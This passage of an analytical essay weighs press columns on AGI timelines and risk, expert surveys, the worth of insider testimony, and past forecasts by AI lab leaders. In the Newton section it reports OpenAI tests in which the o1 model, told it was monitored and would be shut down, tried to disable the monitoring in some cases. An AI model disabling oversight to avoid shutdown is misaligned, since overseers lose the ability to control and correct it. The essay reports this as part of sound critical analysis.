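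The last point makes it hard to argue that a few campaigners produced the result. It also means that some of the experts had barely thought about the question before they took the survey. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't obviously qualify anyone to estimate the chance of human extinction. Grace herself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but she defends them as evidence that researchers aren't confident AI will be safe.

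### What later surveys found

AI Impacts expanded the survey to six publication venues in 2023. In 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported that edition's results, from 2,778 respondents. The next edition took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment |
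|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Not asked in this form |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5%, or 10% from loss of control |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5%, or 10% in one version |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports the details of the latest edition of the survey in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team sent 19,874 invitations, got 2,052 replies (about 10%), and then removed people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the mean was 18.3%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high answers. Klein's 10% has held up well as a description of what researchers believe. It came from a small group answering one version of the question, but by the end of 2024 it was the median for the general version in a much larger survey.

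But the answers varied widely around the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That goes slightly too far, since even 1% would be an alarming answer about most technologies, but it is a fair warning against treating 10% as a consensus.

The dates are even less reliable. The same edition that gave 2042 for machines doing every task gave 2098 for the point at which every occupation could be automated. It is hard to see which occupations would remain for another 56 years if machines could do every task better and more cheaply. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though wording probably contributes. The team also thinks the sample underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish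 less at these venues. Those researchers might well have given earlier dates.

### What Friedman saw

Friedman had the most direct evidence of the three and drew the broadest conclusions from it. In *Our New Promethean Moment*, he describes a demonstration of GPT-4 by Craig Mundie, a former chief research and strategy officer at Microsoft who had early access to test it. Mundie was preparing to brief the board of Planet Word, a language museum that Friedman describes as his wife's. He asked GPT-4 to describe the museum in 400 words, then in 200, then in Arabic, in Mandarin and as a Shakespearean sonnet. Finally, he asked for a poem whose lines began with successive letters of the alphabet. Each answer took seconds, and Friedman could barely sleep that night.

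The demonstration showed that one program could summarise, translate and write verse on request, which was new to most readers in March 2023. But Mundie chose the tasks, and all of them involved rewriting a short description of a museum. Friedman doesn't mention anyone checking the Mandarin or testing whether the model could reason about an unfamiliar problem. He praised the alphabet poem's "stunning creativity" and printed the opening. Its third line reads "Curious minds Planet flock to Word's embrace", which splits the museum's name in two. The same line appears in the reprints in The Irish Times and the Minnesota Star Tribune. Someone may have garbled it in copying, but if GPT-4 wrote it that way, Friedman missed the error while praising the poem.

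Friedman concluded from this evening that AI ranked with the printing press and the scientific revolution, and would change how people work, learn, govern and fight wars. Much of the argument came from Mundie, who had told him before the demonstration that GPT-4 was "mankind's greatest invention to date". The column's only reference to AGI was Mundie's statement that such models would take us "toward" a form of it. Mundie also raised the question of how to govern a technology in private hands. Friedman gave Mundie's old job at Microsoft but didn't mention that the company was OpenAI's main investor.

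Friedman proposed "complex adaptive coalitions" of business, government, educators, rival superpowers and moral philosophers, but didn't say what they should decide. Jacobin's *ChatGPT Will Never Replace Thomas Friedman* (2023) mocked the column as his usual big idea, that vaguely defined revolutionary things are happening ever faster, updated for ChatGPT. This is unkind but mostly fair. Nobody can learn how governments will need to change from a demonstration of verse and translation, and Friedman had been writing about acceleration long before he saw one.

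### Noonan's longer pause

Noonan wrote *A Six-Month AI Pause?* in the week that more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in developing advanced AI. She thought six months was far too short. She wanted a pause of a few years and a "World Congress" to use the time.

She doesn't report using any AI system. Her evidence is Roose's conversation with Bing's chatbot, an essay by Henry Kissinger in her own paper, a television interview with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the letter. Her account omits some details. She repeats the chatbot's talk of viruses and nuclear codes without saying that Roose had asked it for destructive ideas. She also writes that Hinton had expected "it" to take another 20 or 50 years, "but it's here", without saying what "it" is.

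Having watched Silicon Valley for forty years, she adds her own judgment that its leaders are "morally and ethically shallow". She lists accusations against Meta and Google over privacy, monopoly and secrecy, and asks why anyone would let such companies write the moral rules for AI. This is a serious argument, and even a reader who thought language models were overrated could accept it, because it doesn't depend on AGI.

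Kissinger asked what happens if people can't completely control the technology. His question fits badly with Noonan's claim, elsewhere in her column, that AI will be "as benign or malignant as its creators", because without complete control the creators' virtue wouldn't be enough.

### Fast, near or catastrophic

These columns tend to treat three beliefs as one: that AI is advancing fast, that AGI is near, and that the result may be catastrophic. A person can hold any of them without the others. Progress can be fast while AGI is still a long way off, and AGI could arrive soon and turn out well. The typical respondent to the 2022 survey took catastrophe seriously but thought machines that could do everything were decades away.

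| Column | AI is advancing fast | AGI is near | The result may be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein | Yes, in his own voice | Not stated; he never uses the term | Yes, as a possibility, on the word of researchers and the survey |
| Friedman | Yes, from the demonstration | Only Mundie's "toward", without a date | He fears misuse and compares AI to nuclear energy, but doesn't predict disaster |
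| Noonan | Yes, from other people's reports | Not clearly stated | Yes, from Hinton, Kissinger and the letter |

All three columnists assert that AI is advancing fast, but none plainly asserts that AGI is near. A reader could easily have thought they did, especially from Klein's column, which puts Christiano's "months" a few paragraphs before the 10% figure. Together, the two quotations suggest that a catastrophe might be months away, although that claim appears in neither.

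His practical argument doesn't depend on AGI being near, because fast progress is a problem if laws and institutions adapt slowly. But it does need some reason to think the danger is serious, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had doubts about that in the same spring. *If AI scaling is to be shut down* was his response to the open letter, but his objection applies to the columns too. He could imagine a story that began with training the next GPT model and ended with the death of everyone on Earth, but it had "a few too many gaps". He could just as easily imagine one in which the model saved the world, and he couldn't see why the first was a thousand times more likely than the second.

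Klein could reply that if one outcome is irreversible, it may be worth slowing down to avoid it even when a good outcome is more likely, especially if the benefits would still be there a few years later. But this argument works only if the chance of disaster is more than negligible. Klein doesn't describe how a language model would cause an extinction, so he has to rely on the survey and the fears of the people he met in the Bay Area to judge how large that chance is.

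## What did the columns of 2025 claim, and how do their arguments run?

In March 2025, Klein and Roose both put a date on AGI, which none of the columnists had done in the spring of 2023. Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan came out on 4 March and Roose's column ten days later. Newton, Silver and Rothman wrote related pieces in the months around them. All five thought too many people were dismissing AI, but their reasons differed, and some depend much less than others on AGI being close.

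### Klein and the people who called him

Klein opens the episode by describing a strange couple of months, according to a transcript on the podcast site Metacast. Person after person from AI laboratories and government had independently told him that AGI was about to arrive. They meant AI that could do basically anything a human being can do behind a computer, and do it better than most. They had once thought this would take five to fifteen years, but now expected it in two or three, before the end of Donald Trump's second term. "And I think they're right," Klein says.

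Klein doesn't say when they made their earlier estimates, so the change may be smaller than it sounds. Someone who said in 2022 that AGI was five years away could say in 2025 that it was two years away without having changed their mind. Only those who had said ten or fifteen years must have revised their views a lot.

Klein then turns to the doubters, who he thinks need to question their belief that AGI isn't coming. He says AI is not like Web3, the plan to rebuild the internet around cryptocurrency, or vaporware, products that companies announce and never deliver. He had given the crypto comparison a fuller answer in 2023, but in 2025 he dismisses it in a few words. He believes people are about to enter an era unlike any before it and are unprepared, partly because "it's not clear what it would mean to prepare".

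Klein chose Buchanan as a guest partly because no AI company was paying him. Buchanan had also been at the centre of the Biden administration's AI policy, and he says the trend lines he saw in the White House looked very clear. But his forecast is more cautious than the episode's title, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". He expects extraordinarily capable systems within a couple of years. After defining AGI, though, he says he doesn't know if "we'll quite see that in the next four years or so", but he expects something like it. Klein asks about systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, and Buchanan says yes, "or key parts" of those jobs.

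During the interview, Klein adds two pieces of evidence of his own. He had asked Deep Research for a report on the tensions between James Madison's constitutional system and today's polarised national parties. In minutes, it produced a report he thought at least as good as the median one his research teams could produce in days. People at firms that do a lot of coding had also told him they expected humans to write less than half of new code by the end of that year or the next.

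His argument can be set out like this:

1. People in AI laboratories and government expect AGI within two or three years. (A report of others' beliefs.)
2. They base this on the products now coming out and on what they see at work. (Also a report. Anyone can examine the products, but outsiders can't see the rest.)
3. Deep Research can already do in minutes what takes a skilled team days. (Klein's own experience, from one test that he describes.)
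4. Firms that write a lot of software expect AI to write most of it soon. (A report of others' beliefs.)
5. Society hasn't worked out how to prepare. (A judgment, though readers could check it against what governments had done.)
6. People should think about a change this large before it happens. (A value judgment.)

Conclusion: AGI is probably two or three years away, and people who have dismissed it should think again.

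The conclusion has two halves, a date for AGI and Klein's advice to think again, and the date needs much more evidence. To get to it from the first four premises, a reader has to assume that the insiders are good at forecasting, which is hard to establish. Klein's evidence is good enough to support his advice, which even someone who gives AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2028 could follow. His remark that he can't see how such tools could fail to affect the labour market requires only that employers find the tools useful, whether or not AGI arrives.

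### What Roose said he believed

In *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready*, Roose (2025) sets out his views in a series of sentences that begin "I believe". Some readers know the column by its New York Times headline, *Why I'm Feeling the A.G.I*. That headline echoes a question that Roose, quoted by Read, said people had asked him at parties twice in one month: "are you feeling the AGI?"

His main beliefs were:

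1. AI systems have started to surpass humans in several domains, including maths, coding and medical diagnosis, and are getting better every day.
2. Very soon, probably in 2026 or 2027 but possibly in 2025, at least one AI company will claim to have created AGI.
3. People will then argue about whether it counts as "real" AGI, but this mostly won't matter, because humans will be losing their monopoly on human-level intelligence.
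4. No level of government has a realistic plan to reduce the risks of these systems or capture their benefits.
5. Sceptics are giving people a false sense of security.
6. People should start preparing now, even if AGI arrives in 2036 and not in 2026.

The second belief is a forecast about what companies will say. A company could claim to have AGI without having it, or have it and keep quiet for legal or commercial reasons. But by the last item, Roose treats 2026 as the year he expects AGI itself. AGIRecord's *Kevin Roose*, an entry on a website that logs AGI predictions, joins the two sentences into one quotation and lists 2026 as the year he predicts AGI will arrive. Splicing quotations is bad practice, but the date is a fair reading of what he wrote.

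Roose moves from companies claiming AGI to AGI actually existing by relying on his third belief, that arguments about definitions don't matter. This belief is the hardest to test, because it leaves unclear what a critic could point to in 2028 to show that he had been wrong. Definitions also matter a good deal to anyone trying to prepare. A school or a ministry would need one plan for software that answers exam questions brilliantly but needs constant supervision, and a very different one for software that can do a whole job unattended.

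He then gives three arguments. One is about the people who build AI:

1. The employees and executives of the leading AI laboratories tend to be the people most worried about how fast it is improving. (A report of others' beliefs.)
2. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI the year before, told Roose it was now a "near-consensus" that AGI would probably come this decade. (Also a report.)
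3. People who work closely with a technology can judge how fast it is moving. (An assumption.)

Conclusion: the public should take the prospect of AGI seriously.

Brundage's statement gives less support to Roose's dates than it first appears to. "This decade" allows several more years than "2026 or 2027", and Brundage doesn't say, in the words Roose quotes, whose near-consensus it is. It was not the view of AI researchers in general. In the latest AI Impacts surveys, their combined forecasts didn't reach an even chance of machines that could do every task until the 2040s. (Those surveys used a more demanding definition than Roose did, which may account for some of the gap.)

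Another argument is about the technology itself:

1. AI systems outperform humans in maths, coding and medical diagnosis. (A public fact, once someone specifies which humans and which tests.)
2. The systems keep improving. (A public fact.)
3. They will go on improving until they can do almost every cognitive task. (A forecast.)

Conclusion: AGI will arrive soon.

Readers can look up the evidence for this argument's first two premises without knowing anyone in the AI industry. But "surpassing humans" at maths might mean beating a typical adult or beating a professor, and a program that diagnoses written cases better than doctors do hasn't had to take a history from a frightened patient. The disagreement is over the forecast. Someone can accept every test score Roose might cite and still think that the remaining tasks are harder for machines, or that progress will slow before machines can do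 them.

### The case for preparing anyway

Roose's remaining argument doesn't require him to be right about the date. In full, it needs something like these premises:

1. AGI might arrive in 2026, or it might take another decade. (A forecast, and a modest one.)
2. Governments have no realistic plan for it. (A judgment about public facts.)
3. Being caught unprepared would cost much more than preparing. (An estimate, and partly a value judgment, since it involves deciding which losses matter.)
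4. Preparations that start now would do some good whenever AGI arrives. (An assumption.)

Conclusion: people should start preparing now.

This is an argument about costs under uncertainty, of the kind people use when they buy insurance. Let p be the probability that AGI arrives while the preparations are still useful, L the loss if society is unprepared, s the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, and C the cost of preparing. On average, preparing is worth it if

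p × s × L > C

Suppose that L is 100, preparation would prevent half the loss, preparing costs 5, and p is 20%. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.) Without preparation, the expected loss is 20% of 100, or 20. With it, the expected loss is 20% of 50, or 10, and adding the cost of preparing brings the total to 15. On these numbers, preparing is the better choice whenever p is above 10%. A reader can therefore think Roose is probably wrong about AGI and still agree with him about preparing.

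But Roose says people should start preparing now, so the alternative to consider is waiting. Suppose AGI is certain to come eventually, with a 20% chance that it arrives within five years. Preparation costs 5 whenever it starts, and halves the loss. If society starts now and AGI takes longer than five years, updating the plans costs another 3. If society waits and AGI arrives within five years, society suffers the whole loss.

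| Choice | Cost if AGI comes within five years (20%) | Cost if AGI comes later (80%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 5 + 50 = 55 | 5 + 3 + 50 = 58 | 57.4 |
| Wait five years | 100 | 5 + 50 = 55 | 64 |

Starting now costs less on average because there is a small chance that AGI comes soon, and this holds as long as the chance of an early arrival is above about 6%. If everyone knew AGI would come in 2036, starting now would cost 58 and waiting would cost 55. So Roose's sentence, read literally, is too strong. It is right if he means that people should prepare now because nobody can rule out an early date. If AGI were definitely a decade away, he would also have to show that preparing takes most of a decade. For some measures it might, since passing laws and changing what schools teach are slow.

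The example also assumes that preparations begun now would be ready in time. Roose was writing in March 2025 and expected AGI as early as 2026. If starting that late could prevent only a tenth of the loss from an early arrival, the table's figure for starting now and AGI arriving early would rise from 55 to 95. The expected cost of starting now would then be 65.4, and waiting would be slightly better. Preparing may therefore do the most good if AGI arrives several years later than Roose expects.

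A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, recalls that people who see AI as a "normal technology" think the best preparations for superintelligence differ from those for slower, more ordinary progress. Strict limits on who may train large models, for instance, might be worthwhile if AGI is close but a serious mistake if AI turns out to be more like the spreadsheet. If the harm to society from the wrong preparations were 30 instead of 3, starting now would be justified only if AGI had at least a 40% chance of arriving early.

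The commenter also suggests the reply that mishandling slow progress would be better than mishandling superintelligence. That seems right, but being unprepared is already the worst outcome in the table, and the 40% figure still holds. The severity of the worst outcome matters, but so do its likelihood and the damage a false alarm would do.

Roose acknowledges in The New York Times that some technology leaders had a version of this worry, fearing that premature alarm about AGI would lead to heavy-handed regulation. He answers that the Trump administration wanted to speed AI up, and that companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next models and were unlikely to slow down voluntarily. This is a reasonable answer about the United States in early 2025, where overregulation was not the most likely mistake. But it doesn't show that overreacting would do little harm. A government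 trying to speed AI up was also unlikely to make the preparations Roose wanted.

Klein's admission that it isn't clear what preparing would mean causes the most trouble for the argument. If nobody knows what to do, s may be close to zero. With the numbers in the first example, preparation that prevented only 5% of the loss would barely pay for itself even if AGI were certain to arrive. Roose can fairly say that finding out what would help is part of preparing, and that research and planning are cheap compared with the losses he has in mind. This supports spending money on working out a plan. It gives less support to any particular plan, and the case for a particular plan has to come from somewhere else. (Klein pressed Buchanan on exactly this.)

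### Newton, Silver and Rothman

Newton gave similar advice in Platformer three months before Roose. He ends his essay by saying it's fine to hope that progress from ever larger models will stall and give everyone more time, but that people should also plan for a world where it doesn't. He gives no date, and says nobody knows for sure whether the current approach will lead to superintelligence.

His title refers to the "phony comforts" of scepticism. He says sceptics believe that language models only predict text and don't understand concepts as humans do, that making the models bigger has begun to bring smaller gains, that these limits are permanent, and that the industry will therefore never earn back what it has spent. He sums this up as the belief that AI is "fake and sucks", whereas he thinks it is "real and dangerous".

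By "real" Newton means a genuine innovation that will probably sustain a large and profitable industry. Besides his list of uses, he cites ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. This is decent evidence for his claim, since companies rarely spend so much on something worthless, although he admits that investors have misjudged whole sectors before. But it provides little evidence about AGI, since search engines are also real in this sense.

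Newton has less evidence that AI is dangerous, and it is more mixed. Amazon's security chief told The Wall Street Journal that the company was seeing 750 million attempted attacks a day, up from about 100 million six or seven months earlier. Newton offers this as a harm from generative AI, but the passage he quotes includes no estimate of how many attacks involved it. He also cites OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. When testers led o1 to believe they were monitoring it and would shut it down for acting on its goal, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. Newton thinks this is probably no reason to panic, because OpenAI had more or less invited the model to be devious.

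The best part of the essay is Newton's exchange with Gary Marcus, because their disagreement could be settled. Marcus had published problems that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 later got them all right. Newton thinks critics like this are "staring at the floor" of what AI can do while its builders raise the ceiling. Marcus replied that newer models had learned the published examples and often failed on slight variations of them. New variations would test this, but Newton doesn't report trying any. Marcus also pointed out that babies double in size every month or two "until they don't", which is a fair warning about Roose's assumption that progress will continue but doesn't help predict when it will stop.

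Newton's division of critics into two camps is too neat. Benjamin Riley counted at least nine kinds of sceptic in reply, as Willison (2024) noted in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*. Newton concedes that Marcus doesn't exactly say AI is fake and sucks. Marcus expects powerful AI to arrive eventually, but thinks it will take something other than today's generative models. Someone who holds that view could accept Roose's case for preparing without accepting his dates.

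Silver's essay, "It's time to come to grips with AI", is about politics. In the passages Read quotes, he complains that the left is "totally out to lunch" on AI. He observes that Bernie Sanders had mentioned it only once on Twitter, in passing, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez only once, about deepfakes. He also accuses left-wing intellectuals of smug dismissiveness, apparently based on two tweets. Tweet counts are a crude measure of what politicians are thinking about, and they aren't evidence of when AGI will come. But Silver also asks who ought to be preparing, a question Klein and Roose mostly pass over. If AI threatens many people's jobs, it matters whether the politicians who usually speak for workers have thought about it.

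Rothman, who wrote "Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?" for The New Yorker, gave a version of his argument on the magazine's radio show, in WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*. He considers two possible futures. In one, AI learns to improve itself and the technology arrives within a year or two, leaving people little chance to intervene. In the other, it takes longer, and people can still decide which boundaries it shouldn't cross. He mentions a law against computers that pretend to be adults and prey on children.

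Most of Rothman's proposals fit the slower future. He compares AI to the smartphone, which changed people's habits before they had decided whether they wanted it to. His school district was debating a phone ban in 2025, and he found it absurd that the debate had come so late but encouraging that it was happening at all. He wants teachers, parents and people in the arts and media to say what AI should and shouldn't do in their own fields, before engineers and executives decide for them.

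Rothman's idea of readiness differs from Roose's, which is mainly about government plans. It also partly avoids the problem of not knowing what to prepare for. A school doesn't need to know when AGI will arrive to decide that it doesn't want to replace teachers with screens. But Rothman doesn't claim that such conversations would be enough if the fast scenario turns out to be right. He would like a functional government to step in, and says that America doesn't really have one.

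### What had changed since 2023

The most obvious change was that the columns now gave dates. Klein had named no year for AGI in 2023, but in 2025 he estimated that it would arrive by early 2028, and Roose estimated by the end of 2027. Giving a date was braver, since events can contradict it, and more useful to readers, who could do little with the news that something enormous might happen at some unspecified point.

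The columnists also wrote less about extinction in 2025 than in 2023, when fear of it was widespread. Anthropic's chief executive was among those who signed a public statement in 2023 about the "risk of extinction from AI", according to Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025). Wallace-Wells (2025), in *We're already living in the post-A.I. future*, remembers 2023 for Katja Grace's finding that between a third and a half of leading AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equally bad. Klein built much of his 2023 column on an earlier version of Grace's survey, but his introduction to the Buchanan interview doesn't mention extinction. The unknowns he lists there are what will happen to jobs, which country will get to AGI first, and what AGI will mean for war and peace.

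The fear hadn't gone away. Michigan Public's headline is from September 2025, and Maureen Dowd alarmed Times readers with Yudkowsky and Soares that same year. But these particular columnists no longer made it their main warning. One likely reason is that AI had become more useful. In 2023, a columnist who wanted to convey the stakes could cite a strange chatbot, a poem about a museum and a survey about the end of the world. By 2025, Klein could compare the software's work with his own staff's. Another likely reason is that Klein's sources now included people leaving government, who would naturally talk about China, cyberattacks and what the next administration should do.

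Readiness is also easier to argue for. Klein needed some account of how AI would kill everyone to persuade readers that it might, and in 2023 he didn't have one. The argument that governments and employers were unprepared for software that does office work required only that the software keep improving for a few years and that institutions be slow, and few readers would have doubted that institutions are slow.

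## How much is the word of insiders worth as evidence?

Klein based his date for AGI mainly on what people in laboratories and government had told him, and Roose relied on similar testimony. Neither could show readers what those people had seen. Like a jury, readers had to consider what the insiders could have seen and whether they had been talking to each other.

### What insiders can see

AI laboratories use their own models before anyone else does. When Roose talked to Sydney, Bing's chatbot, in February 2023, it ran on an early version of GPT-4, while most people knew only ChatGPT, which ran on an older model. Roose told the writer Jasmine Sun, in *media training (ft. kevin roose)*, that GPT-4 surprised people because hardly anyone had been able to try it. People at OpenAI had tried it, so anyone who took their word that winter would have known about its abilities before they became news.

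But insiders usually see new models only months before the public does. An engineer in March 2025 could describe a model due out that summer, but had to extend a trend to say what would exist in 2028. Outsiders can do that too, using published results. Insiders may do it better, since they know which experiments failed and how much computing power their company has ordered, but they are still predicting something they haven't seen.

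Some insiders also say things their employers would rather they didn't. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a wave of departures from OpenAI in mid-2024, including those of co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a safety team. Another group then made its complaints public, and Roose reported them in the Times. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could end humanity. According to Forlini (2026) in Fortune, the post had more than 150 million views within two days. NDTV reported that Coxon had left Anthropic before his equity vested.

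Insiders who give up money to say something probably believe it, which counters the suspicion that all such talk is salesmanship. But they can still be wrong, and a warning that AI is dangerous isn't a forecast of when AGI will come. Those who leave may also not be typical of insiders. Platformer noted that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that jobs there were still highly sought after.

Chief executives who issue warnings give up less than Coxon did by resigning. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay. Critics called the agreement a cartel. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* notes that in early October Anthropic released a cheaper model, OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface and Google announced a workplace agent. A company in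 the lead loses much less if everyone slows down than if it slows down alone, so a call for everyone to slow down is weaker evidence of its author's beliefs than Coxon's resignation is.

Ben Buchanan wasn't neutral, although he looks like the best witness because he had worked in the White House and no laboratory employed him. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, whose writer used to work for Klein, describes him as trying to convince journalists, policymakers and anyone who would listen. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the American government under both Biden and Trump acted as the "chief enabler" of the companies racing to build AGI. An official who has helped make AI policy a national priority has some reason to think that AI deserves it. It is also unclear how much Buchanan knew beyond what the companies had told him.

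### Marcus's objection: who gains?

Marcus makes the last point more bluntly in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*. He argues that AI companies need people to believe AGI is imminent, because their valuations would otherwise be hard to defend, and that they have misled many officials who lack the technical knowledge to judge for themselves. If he is right, Buchanan is repeating the industry's own claims. Marcus also says that the industry has a long history of overpromising. Most of the United States still had no working driverless cars in 2025, after more than a decade of lavish promises.

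He also points out that Klein left out insiders who were saying something different. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and the investor Marc Andreessen had both suggested that simply training bigger models was bringing diminishing returns. Many other insiders also disagreed, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who told The Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that warnings of existential peril were "complete B.S." According to the journalist Mathew Ingram, LeCun thought the models were barely as smart as an animal. Klein may well have reported his callers accurately, but readers could easily have concluded that insiders agreed.

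The best reply to Marcus is that a motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount what someone says, not to believe the opposite. His argument is strong against chief executives who are raising money but weak against people like Coxon. Ignoring everyone with something at stake would also leave readers with hardly anyone to listen to, because it could rule out insiders he prefers and Marcus himself. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let OpenAI end their partnership once its board declared that AGI had arrived, so Nadella had a commercial reason to play AGI down. Marcus had a book criticising the industry, which he cites in the same post.

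A useful test of an insider's claim is how likely they would be to make it if it were false. A chief executive looking for investors would probably say AGI was close either way, so the statement is weak evidence. A departing employee with no shares has less reason to say it unless they believe it.

### Read's objection: haven't they always said this?

Read focuses more on the insiders' record than on their motives. He says they have been "whispering stuff like this for years", and that even the smartest people in the industry no longer have much credibility on timelines. Amodei is a fair example, since he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that something very like AGI might be two or three years away, and was still saying two or three years in early 2025.

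Read also thinks columnists are too close to insiders. He told Columbia Journalism Review that part of a journalist's job is to keep some distance from the industry, and that a writer who announces that AGI is coming becomes part of it. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* cites crypto as a precedent. Newton admitted in January 2024 that he "deeply regret[ted]" having tried to keep an open mind about crypto, because almost everything he had written about it was at best irrelevant and at worst about things that lost people a lot of money. Less than a year later he was again telling readers that the sceptics were wrong.

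An insider who says "soon" every year gives no information, but one who used to say fifteen years and now says two has changed their mind about something, as at least some of Klein's callers must have done. Insiders also predicted more than dates. Read himself concedes that the models have become much more reliable since 2022 and that more people have found real uses for them, both of which people in the laboratories had predicted.

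Newton's mistake about crypto shows that listening with an open mind to enthusiastic, well-informed people is little protection against being wrong, though it doesn't show that he was also wrong about AI.

### Ten callers

Klein said that person after person had come to him "independently". It is worth seeing how much depends on that word.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive within three years. That is one chance for it and nine against, so the odds are 1 to 9. Then an insider says that AGI is coming. How far this should move the reader depends on how much more likely the insider would be to say so if it were true than if it were false. Suppose it is twice as likely. The odds then double, from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9. To turn odds back into a probability, divide the first number by the two numbers added together:

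2 / (2 + 9) = 2/11, or about 18%

If a second insider says the same thing for separate reasons, the odds double again to 4 to 9, which is about 31%. After ten such insiders the odds have doubled ten times. Ten doublings multiply the first number by 1,024, so the odds are now 1,024 to 9:

1,024 / (1,024 + 9) = 1,024/1,033, or about 99%

Now suppose that all ten got the idea from one researcher's persuasive talk at a dinner. After hearing from the first, the reader could predict what the other nine would say, whether or not the researcher was right. Their calls therefore add no evidence, and the reader's estimate should stay at 18%.

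| Separate sources behind the ten calls | Odds | Probability of AGI within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |

People can call a columnist without coordinating and still have got their opinions from the same sources. Klein's callers probably fall somewhere in the middle of the table. Rival laboratories train different models, so a researcher at Anthropic and one at OpenAI have some separate evidence. But researchers at both companies read the same papers and follow the same test scores, and many of them know each other.

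Roose's own account of the AI world makes it hard to believe that insiders form their views fully independently. He told Sun that people at the leading laboratories often struggled to care about anything except AI, and that the work was "more like a spiritual quest than a job". He compared being in a room full of AI people to being in church, using Émile Durkheim's phrase "collective effervescence" for the joy of sharing a belief with a crowd, though he dislikes it when sceptics dismiss AI as a religion. He also suggested that the field may attract people who grew up reading about superintelligent machines. If so, some insiders expected AGI before they had seen any evidence from inside a laboratory. Insiders may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent witnesses.

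If ten callers amount to two or three separate sources, they raise the reader's estimate from 10% to between 31% and 47%. That is enough to justify taking AGI seriously, but not enough to justify Klein's "I think they're right" unless the reader started well above 10%.

The doubling also gives some witnesses too much weight. Suppose that 90% of chief executives would say AGI was near if it were, and 80% would say so even if it weren't. Each statement then multiplies the odds by only 90/80, or 1.125, and even ten independent chief executives would raise a 10% probability to 27%.

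### Who phones a columnist

People who expect AGI in two years have an urgent reason to call a columnist at the Times that people who expect it in thirty years lack. In a hypothetical laboratory of 1,000 people, 100 expect AGI soon and 900 don't. If half of the believers talk to a journalist but only one in a hundred of the doubters does, the journalist hears from 50 believers and 9 doubters. About 85% of the journalist's sources then expect AGI soon, compared with 10% of the laboratory.

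Those numbers are invented, but Klein's description of people "coming to me" suggests that something like this was happening, and Buchanan was by all accounts seeking journalists out. If ten independent callers each double the odds, and seven doubters who never called would each have halved them, only three doublings are left, and the probability is 47% instead of 99%.

A columnist can correct for the bias of hearing from insiders who volunteer their views by choosing whom to contact. Asking twenty researchers chosen without regard to their views would take a few days and give readers better evidence than any number of volunteers. Surveys do roughly this, but they have trouble reaching people at the leading companies.

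### What laboratory leaders predicted

Public forecasts are easier to judge than private calls because they have names and dates attached. Several of the best-known forecasts from 2024 and 2025 have now reached their target dates.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of xAI, 2024: AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025: agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce | 2025 | Mostly missed, with programming as the exception |
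| Kevin Weil of OpenAI, early 2025: ChatGPT will do things in the real world, such as booking hotels | 2025 | The product arrived but was unreliable |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 at the latest | Missed, though Anthropic came close in 2026 |
| Altman, June 2025: systems that can work out new insights will probably arrive | 2026 | Came true, most clearly in mathematics |

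The computer scientist Cal Newport argues against Altman and Weil in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* He had reported that ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's tool for carrying out tasks online, spent fourteen minutes trying to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had spoken of "overpredictions going on in the industry" and thought this would be the decade of the agent, not the year. Newport is a little hard on Altman, who wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce. Altman's forecast was also fairly accurate for programming. Newport treats coding agents as already existing when Altman made the forecast, but Anthropic didn't release Claude Code until February 2025.

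Altman's own later account fits Newport's verdict. In December 2026, ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported him saying that at the start of that year people used models for some coding but did not generally build whole applications with them. If even coding agents weren't mainstream by January 2026, agents had hardly joined the workforce in 2025.

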